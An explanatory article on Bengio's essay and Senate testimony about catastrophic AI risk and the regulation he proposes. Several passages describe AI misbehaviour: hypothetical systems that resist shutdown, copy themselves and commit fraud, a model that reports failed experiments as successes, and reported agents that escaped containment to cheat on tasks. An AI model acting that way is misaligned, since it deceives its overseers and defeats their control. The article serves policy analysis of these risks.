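# Yoshua Bengio's "Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks"

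## The essay and the Senate testimony behind it

*Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) is an essay by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern artificial intelligence possible. Bengio argues that AI systems may soon match and then exceed human abilities, and that they could cause a catastrophe. He wants governments to act beforehand by regulating developers, agreeing on international rules and paying for safety research. The essay appeared in *Harvard Data Science Review*, an MIT Press journal. It is a revised transcription of testimony he gave to a United States Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.

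The journal ran the essay in Special Issue 5, "Future Shock: Grappling With the Generative AI Revolution". Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound on request. In advertising a panel with the editors, UMass Amherst (2023) listed several of the issue's questions, including whether the speed of change was putting unsustainable pressure on accepted norms. The issue's editorial, *Future Shock* (Leslie and Meng, 2024), dates from May 2024. Its policy forum had a public launch that June at Queen Mary University of London, which traces the issue's title to Alvin Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock*.

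Bengio told the launch audience that nobody yet knows how to build AI that will not harm people if it puts its own preservation first. Other panellists had different priorities. According to Queen Mary University of London, Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries questioned the media's focus on "existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival), and Shmyla Khan of the Digital Rights Foundation objected to "policy panics" over generative AI.

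### The hearing of 25 July 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law called the hearing "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". Bengio testified with Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how people can keep control of AI, and Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

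The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened the hearing by saying he had already concluded that the country needs a regulatory agency, and that it should invest in research on defences as well as write rules (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He then listed standards on which he saw bipartisan agreement, beginning with licensing for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. He welcomed the voluntary commitments that the White House had just obtained from seven AI companies, but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

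Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, worried more about corporate power and access to the courts. He and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that social media companies have from many lawsuits.

The witnesses mostly agreed with Blumenthal. Russell supported licensing, third-party testing and a national agency. Bengio also wanted an agency, because no legislature could write every necessary rule in advance. Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests before release but did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran them. At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal spoke of "bipartisan unanimity" that the federal government had to provide guidance.

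That unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds, since nobody on the panel doubted the danger. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six of the subcommittee's "Oversight of AI" hearings, of which this was the second, and argues that the technology industry dominated the witness lists and that senators absorbed its assumption that AI is unstoppable. The first criticism fits this hearing badly because two of the three witnesses were professors, although Leach classifies Bengio under both academia and industry. The second fits rather well, given how the senators treated the idea of a pause. Bengio and Russell had both signed a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Blumenthal mentioned a pause only to say that he did not think it would happen,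 and the discussion moved on to competition with China.

Bengio's case exists in three versions, which differ in what they propose. The fullest account of his thinking at the time of the hearing is the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which covers his own history, then scenarios of harm, then a dozen specific measures. In it he asks for licences, registration and independent audits, and mentions liability only in passing, as one incentive for developers to take care. In his spoken statement he gave liability a more prominent place, beside licences and audits, and left registration out. He also said there that the world should spend at least as much on safeguards as on making AI more capable. The essay came last, and its abstract covers the same three areas of action and stresses democratic control of powerful systems, whether companies or governments hold them. Quotations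 below come from the testimony except where the text names another work.

Some of Bengio's more striking remarks appear in neither prepared text. For instance, he told Blumenthal, in answer to a question, that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of a hundred". He uses "rogue AI" to mean a system that pursues harmful goals outside human control. He called the figure a calculation but didn't show how he reached it, so it is safer to treat it as a guess.

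### From deep learning to AI safety

Bengio began working on artificial neural networks as a graduate student in the 1980s. A neural network is a program made of many simple units. It learns a task from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between them, so nobody has to write out the rules. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, and it underlies ChatGPT and its rivals. Bengio joined the Université de Montréal in 1993 and later founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Fortune (2023) ranks the award among the highest honours in computer science.

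Bengio had already worked on the social side of AI. He helped draft the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI and the Asilomar AI Principles, and he sat on the Canadian government's advisory council on AI. According to TIME, he also signed a letter with Hinton and Russell against offensive weapons that operate without meaningful human control. His concerns in those years included race and gender discrimination and the concentration of power in a few hands, and he still holds them. In its introduction to an interview with him, Obsolete reports that he considers the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one.

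Bengio had not previously treated superhuman AI as a problem for the near future. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a blog post of June 2023, responds to the objection that nobody can make safety rules for a machine that does not exist, just as nobody could have regulated aeroplanes before the Wright brothers. Bengio writes that he used to think exactly like this. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then led him to shorten his estimate for the arrival of superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, and he had 95% confidence in the new range. He has since expressed regret for not taking such dangers seriously earlier in his career, in an interview introduced by Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 69* (2026).

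In the testimony, Bengio describes the change in his timeline for human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people on most cognitive tasks. He had thought it plausible "somewhere between a few decades and a century" away, but by July 2023 he thought "a few years to a couple of decades". The blog post uses a different milestone, but the ranges nearly coincide, probably because Bengio expects AI that reaches human level to surpass it, given the advantages of digital computers over brains.

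The effect of scale surprised Bengio. The jump in chatbots' abilities came from combining enormous amounts of data and computing power with a method that he says was not revolutionary. Hinton believed that researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought that some aspects of reasoning were still missing. Bengio added that his own work led him to believe a breakthrough on these could be close.

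This timeline is Bengio's expert judgement and doesn't come from a forecasting model. Since the last few years surprised him, a reader may fairly question why he should be trusted about the next twenty. But the case for acting doesn't depend on the early date being the likely one. Bengio was troubled by the five-year end of the range because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need longer than that to prepare.

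Forecasts alone don't explain who worries about AI risk and who doesn't. In the testimony, Bengio attributes the same shortened range to LeCun, who then worked for Meta. In May 2023 Bengio and Hinton endorsed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun publicly disagreed with it, as he had with the March letter. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) suggests looking at motives as well as arguments in this dispute. He names industry's commercial interests and the difficulty researchers like himself have in accepting that their work might do severe harm.

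The testimony is one of several related pieces Bengio wrote that year. The FAQ answers objections to his position one by one, partly, he says, because he would like someone to convince him that there is nothing to worry about. *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, which the *Journal of Democracy* published in September, develops a plan for non-profit laboratories to build defences against rogue AI, and concedes that licensing could give dangerous power to the few who hold licences. In his December *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for a Senate forum on AI, he demands that developers of potentially catastrophic systems show them to be safe before full training and deployment. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio referred readers to the July testimony for a "comprehensive description" of the risks. He went on to chair an international scientific report on AI safety, as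 he recounts in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

### What the terms mean

Bengio's proposals mainly concern the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, known as frontier AI, and the few developers who train them. A program that only reads X-rays is not frontier AI, however well it reads them.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or society intend. Bengio compares it to a contract between two companies. The company that writes the contract cannot foresee every circumstance, so the contractor can follow the wording of the agreement and still defeat its purpose. Similarly, an AI system may follow the goal its designers specified even if it "understands" that they meant something else. Bengio thinks the problem already exists in small ways, such as when a chatbot insults a user or a vision system recognises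 Black faces less reliably than others. This definition is broad enough that someone can accept both examples as real faults without accepting his view of what far more capable systems would do.

Four kinds of rule recur in the testimony and the hearing, and people often confuse them.

In his testimony, Bengio proposed requiring developers to register models above a compute threshold, a specified amount of computation used in training. A developer would have to tell the government that it had trained such a model, or was training one, but registration alone would not require it to get permission.

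Licensing goes further, because the activity is illegal until the government permits it, and the permission carries conditions. Bengio compares it to the licensing of airline pilots. Very few people may fly a passenger jet, and the authorities select them for skill and trustworthiness. He wanted licences for the companies and people with access to highly capable systems. Approving a particular model is a related but separate matter. Aviation requires both, since a qualified pilot still needs an aircraft that has passed its tests. Amodei was thinking of such tests when he compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes at the hearing. Bengio moved towards model approval in December, when he likened a powerful model to a new drug that its manufacturer must prove safe.

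An independent audit is an examination by someone the developer does not control. An outside accountant, for example, checks a company's books so that investors need not take the figures on trust. An audit produces information, but it stops nothing unless a regulator, a customer or a court acts on the result. It is also only as good as the available tests. Accountants have had a long time to develop theirs, but Amodei told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that, without a way to measure the risks, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

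Liability applies after harm has occurred. If a faulty toaster burns down a kitchen, the manufacturer may have to pay, which gives it a reason to build better toasters even if no official inspects them. In Hendrix's transcript, Russell raises a harder case, in which a company sells enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer makes a bomb. Russell thought the seller should bear some of the blame, whatever warning it had printed on the packet. He had in mind developers who release powerful models for anyone to download, though he admitted it was not clear exactly where liability should lie. Liability is also harder to apply to the disasters that most concern Bengio, because no company could pay for them.

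A government can adopt any of these rules without the others. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, required developers to report models trained with very large amounts of computation. Bengio called it an important first step towards registration and pointed out that it imposed no controls. Officials who can only require reports might learn that a dangerous model exists and still have no authority to stop it.

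## Why Bengio thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

Bengio's argument is a chain of claims, which he spreads over several pages of the testimony and mixes with examples. In order, they run like this:

1. AI may reach human level soon, perhaps within a few years.
2. Computers have advantages over brains, so AI that matches people will probably go on to surpass them.
3. Competence is separate from goals. A system that solves problems well can serve any purpose, including a terrible one.
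4. Nobody knows how to specify a goal so completely that a system cannot meet it in some unwanted way.
5. Very capable systems could therefore do enormous harm, through human malice, by accident or by escaping human control.
6. Governments need years to prepare, so they should act before anyone can prove that the danger is real.

Bengio's claims about timing, computers, goals and specification are empirical, so evidence can count for or against them. He infers from those claims that enormous harm could follow. His call to act before there is proof is a judgement about caution, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it.

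### Competence without good goals

Bengio expects machines to overtake people mostly because of the advantages of digital hardware. Many computers can learn from different material at the same time and then pool the results. Bengio writes in his FAQ that computers can exchange trillions of numbers this way, while human speech carries a few bits per second. In his testimony, he estimates that a person reading every day would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to get through what ChatGPT learned from in a few months. Programs are also easy to copy and don't age.

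Copying matters most if the program can do AI research. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a 2024 blog post, Bengio writes that a company with one system as good as the best human researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it without a break. AI might then go from human level to far beyond it in months, even if the copies could only do research. But he does not expect intelligence to grow without limit. In Obvia, IVADO and Mila's *The Major Risks of Generative AI* (2024), a collection of written answers by speakers from an August 2023 panel in Montreal, he calls an AI "singularity" rather implausible because many problems are too hard for any computer of limited power.

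A superhuman system that did only what people really wanted would be a great benefit, but Bengio worries that intelligence does not make a system pursue good goals. Researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines, for example by training one solely to win at Go. A chatbot needs only a new instruction to switch from summarising a report to writing disinformation. Some people object that intelligence and goals cannot be separated so neatly, and that a machine told never to harm anyone would keep following that instruction. Bengio concedes that most people cannot simply discard their compassion, but a minority manage to ignore it, and nearly everyone takes on new goals when they join a company.

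People with good intentions face a different difficulty, which Bengio explains by comparison with a contract. Party B can keep the letter of its agreement with Party A and still break its spirit. Suppose a city pays a contractor for each pothole it fills. The contractor may fill hundreds of tiny ones and leave the large one outside the hospital, even though it knows what the city wanted. Bengio uses this comparison to answer people who trust a really intelligent machine to work out what its makers meant. The machine could understand what they meant and still pursue the slightly different goal they gave it. Economists have studied such problems for decades, and Bengio notes that work on them won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics.

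Bengio later put the same idea more formally. A developer gives a system a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S, which is an approximate description in ordinary language of what the system must not do. If the system can easily achieve G under every reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If G is hard to achieve within those limits, the system has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will tend to find readings of S that permit what the developer wanted to forbid. Bengio compares this to a team of lawyers looking for the most profitable way to obey the law. On this account, the danger is greatest when a very capable system has a very difficult task, which is also when people would most like to use one.

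The analogy is imperfect because a contractor breaks the spirit of a contract out of an existing desire for money, whereas an AI system has only the goals that its training and instructions produced. Bengio partly acknowledges this difference, but it does not reassure him, since engineers design how a system learns and cannot easily inspect what it has learned. Contracts also work fairly well in practice, because courts fill the gaps and cheating contractors lose business. Bengio replies that societies usually close a loophole only after someone has exploited it, and he told the Senate that with superhuman AI "we may only have a few chances" to get this right.

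### Malice, accident and loss of control

The testimony describes three scenarios. In the first, people use AI as a weapon. Someone might ask a system trained on molecular biology to design a pathogen, or ask another system to write a computer virus that defeats existing defences. Both crimes were possible before AI but took rare skills, and Bengio fears that AI will enable many more people to commit them. In his most extreme version, the system itself orders DNA online from several companies and hires people to assemble the parts, who need not know what they are making.

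In the second scenario, nobody intends any harm. A lender's algorithm turns down applicants of colour because its makers trained it on biased records, which Bengio says happens often. He also imagines military officers trusting a computer's subtly wrong advice during a nuclear alert. It is odd to group two cases that differ so much in scale, and only the nuclear one could be a catastrophe in the sense of his title.

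Loss of control, the scenario that makes Bengio's case distinctive, requires an AI system whose goal includes or implies keeping itself running. Someone could give a system that goal on purpose. The essay's abstract mentions both intentional and unintentional loss of control, and Bengio believes that a small minority of people would welcome being ruled by machines. The goal could also arise as a means to something harmless, because a system cannot finish its task if it is switched off. AI safety researchers call self-preservation a convergent instrumental goal, meaning a subgoal that helps with almost any main goal. Other examples are acquiring power and gaining knowledge. If people then try to switch the system off, its goal conflicts with theirs.

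Bengio argues that shutting down a dangerous AI system might not work, because it might have copied itself elsewhere by then or grown more powerful without anyone noticing, and people who depended on its services might resist. He thinks we could build a superhuman "oracle" that only answers questions and has no goals of its own, and he is quite confident that it would be safe. But someone could write a simple program that keeps asking the oracle what to do next and then does it. Hobbyists did this with ChatGPT in 2023, using a tool called Auto-GPT.

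Bengio soon revised his list of dangers. For the Montreal panel, he named dangerous uses, excessive concentration of power and loss of control, and he included existing human rights violations under concentration of power. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists much the same three: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Accidents with ordinary tools no longer have their own category. The newer list suits his argument better because all three dangers could be catastrophic.

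### The burden of proof

The weakest passage in the testimony is a series of rhetorical questions. Bengio imagines a superhuman AI that is expert at programming and hacking and has internet access and a bank account. He asks whether it would be impossible for this AI to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud or trading, pay people to carry out tasks, recruit organised criminals, manipulate elections, or design a biological weapon. He concludes that strong guarantees against all this are hard to get "once we consider the premise of superhuman AI capabilities".

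Bengio's argument depends almost entirely on the premise that the AI is, by definition, better than any person at hacking and persuasion. Nobody could show that such a system would fail at fraud. Bengio has therefore shown that a disaster is conceivable if such a system exists, but not that it is likely. He also puts the burden of proof on sceptics by asking them to show that a disaster is impossible, which they could never do.

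He does this deliberately. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that nobody would let a plane take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land. That standard is reasonable for aircraft, where the manufacturer has to prove that the plane is safe. But people apply it because they know that aircraft crash. For a machine that nobody has built, they need at least a rough idea of the odds of disaster before deciding how much proof of safety to demand.

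Bengio offered a way to work them out. His FAQ asks readers to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that regulation does not change:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
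- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If B and C are independent, the middle term is the chance that at least one of them happens. A reader who answers 50% to every question gets a risk of about 19%. A reader who gives A, B and C a 10% chance each, and existing defences a 90% chance of holding, gets about 0.2%. Neither set of answers is absurd, but the results differ by a factor of about a hundred. The exercise helps people find where they disagree, but it leaves out some routes to disaster, such as a superhuman AI so expensive that only a government or a giant company could afford it.

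Some critics liken Bengio's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. By that logic, any threat of extinction would deserve action, however unlikely. Bengio answers that the probabilities here are not tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. He trusts such figures about as much as economists' long-range predictions, and agrees that they cannot settle policy on their own. That seems right, since people who build AI are not necessarily experts in predicting catastrophes. Their 5% guess is a good enough reason to investigate the risk, but not a sufficient basis for deciding how much a government should spend or what it should forbid.

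### Three sceptics

Jocelyn Maclure, a McGill University philosopher who took part in the Montreal panel, wants binding regulation of AI and worries about discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation. But according to Obvia, IVADO and Mila's record of his answers, he did not think that recent progress made an uncontrollable superintelligence imminent "or even likely". He saw no good reason to expect that "inorganic entities with no will of their own" would try, and be able, to dominate human civilisation. He acknowledged that this position needed an argument and sketched one. Animal intelligence evolved over a long time in organisms that had to stay alive, and some of its properties may depend on living cells. Human thinking also involves desires, emotions and a body. He added that one can believe all this without believing in anything supernatural.

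Bengio has a good answer to part of this. He accepts that AI lacks "true" intelligence if the phrase means thinking as people do, because only the system's abilities and goals matter for his purposes. Consciousness may not matter either. He notes in the FAQ that a virus has hardly any intelligence and could still destroy humanity. He and Maclure disagree more about will. Bengio thinks that having a goal is enough, and that a Go program has one. Maclure could reply that a Go program has only ever tried to play Go.

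Caroline Lequesne, who teaches public law at Université Côte d'Azur, objects instead to "the sacrifice of the present in the name of a hypothetical future". She accepts that the darkest scenarios are possible, "even probable", though not yet proven, and thinks society should guard against them. But AI already helps people manipulate public opinion and make pornographic deepfakes, and its first victims tend to be economically or socially vulnerable. If leaders spend all their political energy on future disasters, these victims go unprotected and the companies responsible learn that they can do as they like.

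Bengio finds this choice strange. He says nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of children in forced labour, or to ignore rising seas because there are droughts today. He adds that audits and oversight would help with both kinds of harm, and that public alarm about extinction had sped up political discussion of AI in general. The point about audits is convincing, but the climate comparison is less so, because parliaments have limited time and a law written for a handful of frontier developers may do nothing for the victim of a deepfake. Lequesne's argument is also about priorities, so no evidence about superhuman AI could refute it.

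Yann LeCun rejects the loss-of-control scenario more bluntly than either of them. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and some social animals a drive for dominance, because these traits helped their ancestors reproduce. AI did not evolve this way, so they argue it would have these drives only if somebody built them in. LeCun has also argued for years that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers can design later systems to respect limits.

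LeCun and Bengio both start from the premise that competence is separate from goals. LeCun infers that people can give a machine safe goals, while Bengio infers that they can give it dangerous goals or get the safe ones slightly wrong. Bengio's scenario doesn't require an evolved instinct for self-preservation, because a machine could try to preserve itself as a means to some other end. Whether systems that companies train and test with care would do this is an empirical question that neither man could settle by argument in 2023.

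Bengio argues that companies can profit from products that harm other people, and he cites the fossil fuel industry and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. He is responding to some optimists who think companies will take the necessary care of their own accord because nobody wants to buy a dangerous product.

### The evidence since 2023

In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio estimated that misuse of AI would directly threaten democracy and national security within one to three years. He wrote that loss of control might come in as little as five years, though "with great uncertainty". There is now evidence on the speed of progress and on biological misuse, and some on loss of control.

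Progress since Bengio testified has supported his view of how fast AI would advance. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-4, the leading model when Bengio testified, had a horizon of about four minutes. By February 2026 the best result was about 14 and a half hours, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the time horizon doubles every four months. METR (2026) had earlier given a doubling time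 of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In the version it released in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Increasing the horizon by the same factor is also not always equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the progress just after GPT-4 less impressive, but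 it does little to discount the recent gains, which are well beyond that range.

A more serious doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to real work. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and AI developers can train models intensively on such problems. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and according to Newsroom America, its staff considered none of the results useful. The newest models were nonetheless rated "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google found in their own daily work. He calculates that, for tasks a model completes 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

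Researchers can now look inside a company to study Bengio's idea that AI would speed up AI research, and METR did so at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that outsiders cannot properly check these findings because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A doubling is far short of the leap in a few months that Bengio described, but it is still substantial. It is now harder to maintain, as Maclure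 did in 2023, that recent progress gives no sign of superhuman AI approaching. Maclure also doubted that such a system would seek power, and the findings don't address that doubt because METR was measuring competence.

The evidence on biology is less favourable to Bengio. AI models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but making a pathogen also requires manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. They gave some of 153 novices access to AI models and compared how many in each group completed a core set of tasks. The AI made no significant difference. This is direct evidence against the fear that a chatbot could turn an amateur into a capable biologist, at least with the models of mid-2025. Those models are now about a year and a half old,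 and AI is advancing quickly. The trial also didn't cover trained biologists with bad intentions, or Bengio's extreme case of a system that hires other people to do the laboratory work.

Loss of control is the hardest of his claims to test, because only the event itself would be conclusive evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, experts are divided over how likely it is. The report's contributors judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities, but that those abilities were improving. They also discussed early warning signs in laboratory tests, including models that deceive and models that can tell when they are being tested. The second ability makes safety tests especially hard to rely on, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards. Bengio chairs the report, so it is not an independent check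 on his views, although it draws on a large international group of experts who disagree with one another. The warning signs are evidence against LeCun's expectation that dangerous behaviour will appear only where someone builds it in, but they fall well short of showing that a system could keep control away from people determined to take it back.

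## What Bengio asks governments to do, and how his proposals changed

In his testimony, Bengio names four conditions that must hold before an AI system can do major harm. He calls them "choke points" because a government could reduce the danger at any of them.

- **Access** covers who can use or alter a powerful system, and what rules they have to follow.
- **Misalignment** includes a conflict with society's values even when the system obeys its operator. A model that loyally helps a terrorist is misaligned in this sense.
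- **Raw intellectual power** is how well the system understands the world and makes plans. It depends on algorithms, computing power and data.
- **Scope of actions** is how much the system can affect, directly or through people, and how well society can limit the damage. Bengio points out that a system controlling weapons is more dangerous than one controlling a building's heating.

He then lists a dozen measures without saying which condition each one addresses. Some would fit in several places, but this is a reasonable way to sort them:

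| Condition | Measures in the testimony |
|---|---|
| Access | Licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems; a rule that only licence holders may obtain the most advanced models and their source code; partly automated screening of dangerous requests |
| Misalignment | Documents on development and safety before training, before deployment and afterwards, for auditors to check; strict rules or bans for advanced AI that may develop its own goals, until there is clear evidence that it is safe |
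| Raw intellectual power | Registration of models above a compute threshold; records of the size and scope of training data; ethics boards in laboratories whose work could bring rapid advances |
| Scope of actions | Limits on what powerful systems can do online or with other tools; labels on AI-generated content; social media and email accounts tied to someone who has shown ID in person; controls on biotechnology companies' sensitive data and new organisms |

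### One model under Bengio's rules

Suppose a company wants to build Heron, a model that designs drugs and runs the experiments itself. The company needs a licence, and so do the staff who will handle the finished model. The company registers Heron because the training will exceed the compute threshold. It also records that Heron will be trained on most of the internet as well as on molecular biology data. From this the regulator can tell that Heron is a general-purpose system and could learn to manipulate people.

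Before training starts, the company writes down what could go wrong. Before release, outside auditors test Heron and find that it sometimes reports failed experiments as successes, because its training rewarded success. The regulator keeps it off the market until the company fixes the fault. Once on sale, Heron can control laboratory robots but can't order DNA or browse the web freely. If a customer asks it for a deadlier flu virus, screening software alerts the staff.

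If major harm requires all four conditions, blocking one is enough, and the other barriers are backups. But they could all fail together. A thief who copies Heron's parameters bypasses the licence, the screening and the limits on tools at once. A sufficiently capable Heron might also get past its limits without help. Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026, that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks. Raw intellectual power therefore differs from the other conditions, because enough of it weakens the controls on the rest.

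One of Bengio's proposed bans, on AI that might develop its own goals, is much broader than it looks. His example is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI had already used a form of it to make ChatGPT more helpful. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), Bengio acknowledged that it was the state-of-the-art way to turn AI systems into agents. A strict ban would now stop most frontier development.

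### Binding rules at home and abroad

Most of the dozen measures fall under the first of Bengio's three main requests, which is for binding national and international rules. He wanted AI to face tougher scrutiny than medicines, transport or nuclear power, and he wanted criminal law to restrict or prohibit AI with dangerous capabilities. National regulators would enforce minimum global standards, and trade barriers would pressure countries that ignored them. Because officials would also need to revise the rules quickly, Bengio offered Canada's proposed AI law as a model. It set broad objectives and left the details to regulations, which are easier to change.

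Internationally, he wanted a treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency would set common standards for access, cybersecurity, safety and fairness. A few days after the hearing, Bengio told a US advisory committee that the immediate priority was to talk to China (Bengio, 2023, *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*). The two countries would agree on safety principles and promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other or destabilise each other's governments and economies. Others would join later, including poor countries with no AI industry, which would share in the benefits of AI. Bengio wanted them in the treaty because biological and computer viruses cross borders easily.

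Bengio's position on licences has moved back and forth. In 2023 he asked for them outright. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) use more cautious wording in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by 25 researchers released that October and published in *Science* the following May. They write that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems. They want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and to relax if progress slows. This has a political advantage, because people who don't believe AI will become dangerous can accept rules they expect never to apply. The softer wording may reflect what 25 people could agree on, so it is weak evidence that Bengio had changed his mind.

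In November 2025, Bengio emphasised transparency about how developers manage risk. Hersey (2025), in *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*, reports that he recommended the EU's AI Act as a possible model. But at the Security Council ten months later, he said that "Frontier AI should be licensed like other critical technologies", and named medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He no longer made licensing depend on a future milestone. He may think that AI has now reached that milestone, given the incidents he described in the same speech.

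Bengio's demands on audits have become stricter. In the *Science* paper, he and his colleagues ask for outside auditors to work on site from the start of a model's development, with full access to its inner workings and permission to retrain it. They keep registration and add protection for whistleblowers. They also want developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cross certain red lines. Heron's makers could no longer hand over the model and wait for auditors to find a fault. They would have to explain why it couldn't help someone make a pathogen, and the regulator could reject the explanation. A safety case is easy to make for a weak model, since it can't do much damage. In 2026 Bengio repeated his December 2023 demand for proof of safety before training as well as before deployment.

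Liability has become more important in his proposals too. The *Science* paper proposes holding developers liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, which can include harms from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they can't predict. At the Security Council, Bengio said liability insurance should be compulsory. An insurer that expects to pay for Heron's mistakes will charge a careless developer more, and may send its own inspectors. This would work best for accidents that insurers can price and pay for. Nuclear power, one of Bengio's own examples, shows the limit of this approach, because many countries cap what a plant's operator must pay after a disaster.

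In his 2024 paper on security, Bengio recognised a more basic problem with the treaty, which is that nobody had a reliable way to check whether a country was keeping an AI agreement. Software is hard to inspect, so he hoped to build checks into the specialised chips that AI needs, which only a few suppliers can make. He thought governments might refuse to sign a treaty until such technology existed. He still calls for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, as BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reports. But the IAEA began with physical material that inspectors could weigh and seal, and an AI agency would first have to invent an equivalent.

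Strict licensing could also leave a few corporations in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. Bengio proposes requiring "a substantial fraction" of licence holders to spread the benefits, through public funding or goals that serve the whole world. He doesn't specify how large a fraction, or who would pay for it. If training a frontier model costs billions, a public-spirited laboratory could hold a licence and still be unable to afford the computers. This safeguard therefore requires governments to spend heavily as well as pass a licensing law.

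### Open research on safety

Bengio's second request is for much more research on AI safety and governance. His first request depends on this research, because a regulator can't demand proof that Heron is safe if nobody knows how to prove it. He wanted the research to be open to everyone and to protect human rights and democracy. In his statement to the advisory committee, he suggested giving academic laboratories more money and getting it to them faster.

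At the hearing, Bengio proposed matching the world's spending on AI capabilities. According to Hendrix, Russell estimated there that start-ups trying to build general-purpose AI at or above human level were receiving about $10 billion a month. He put that at roughly ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation and concluded that no government agency could match it. Most of the money would have to come from companies, either by choice or because rules required them to spend it.

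In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues ask companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They call this comparable to spending on capabilities, although a company that gave safety a third could still spend twice as much on capabilities. Even a third would be a large increase, since they cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They also acknowledge that more money might not be enough, because some of the problems may need breakthroughs and they don't know whether researchers can solve them in time.

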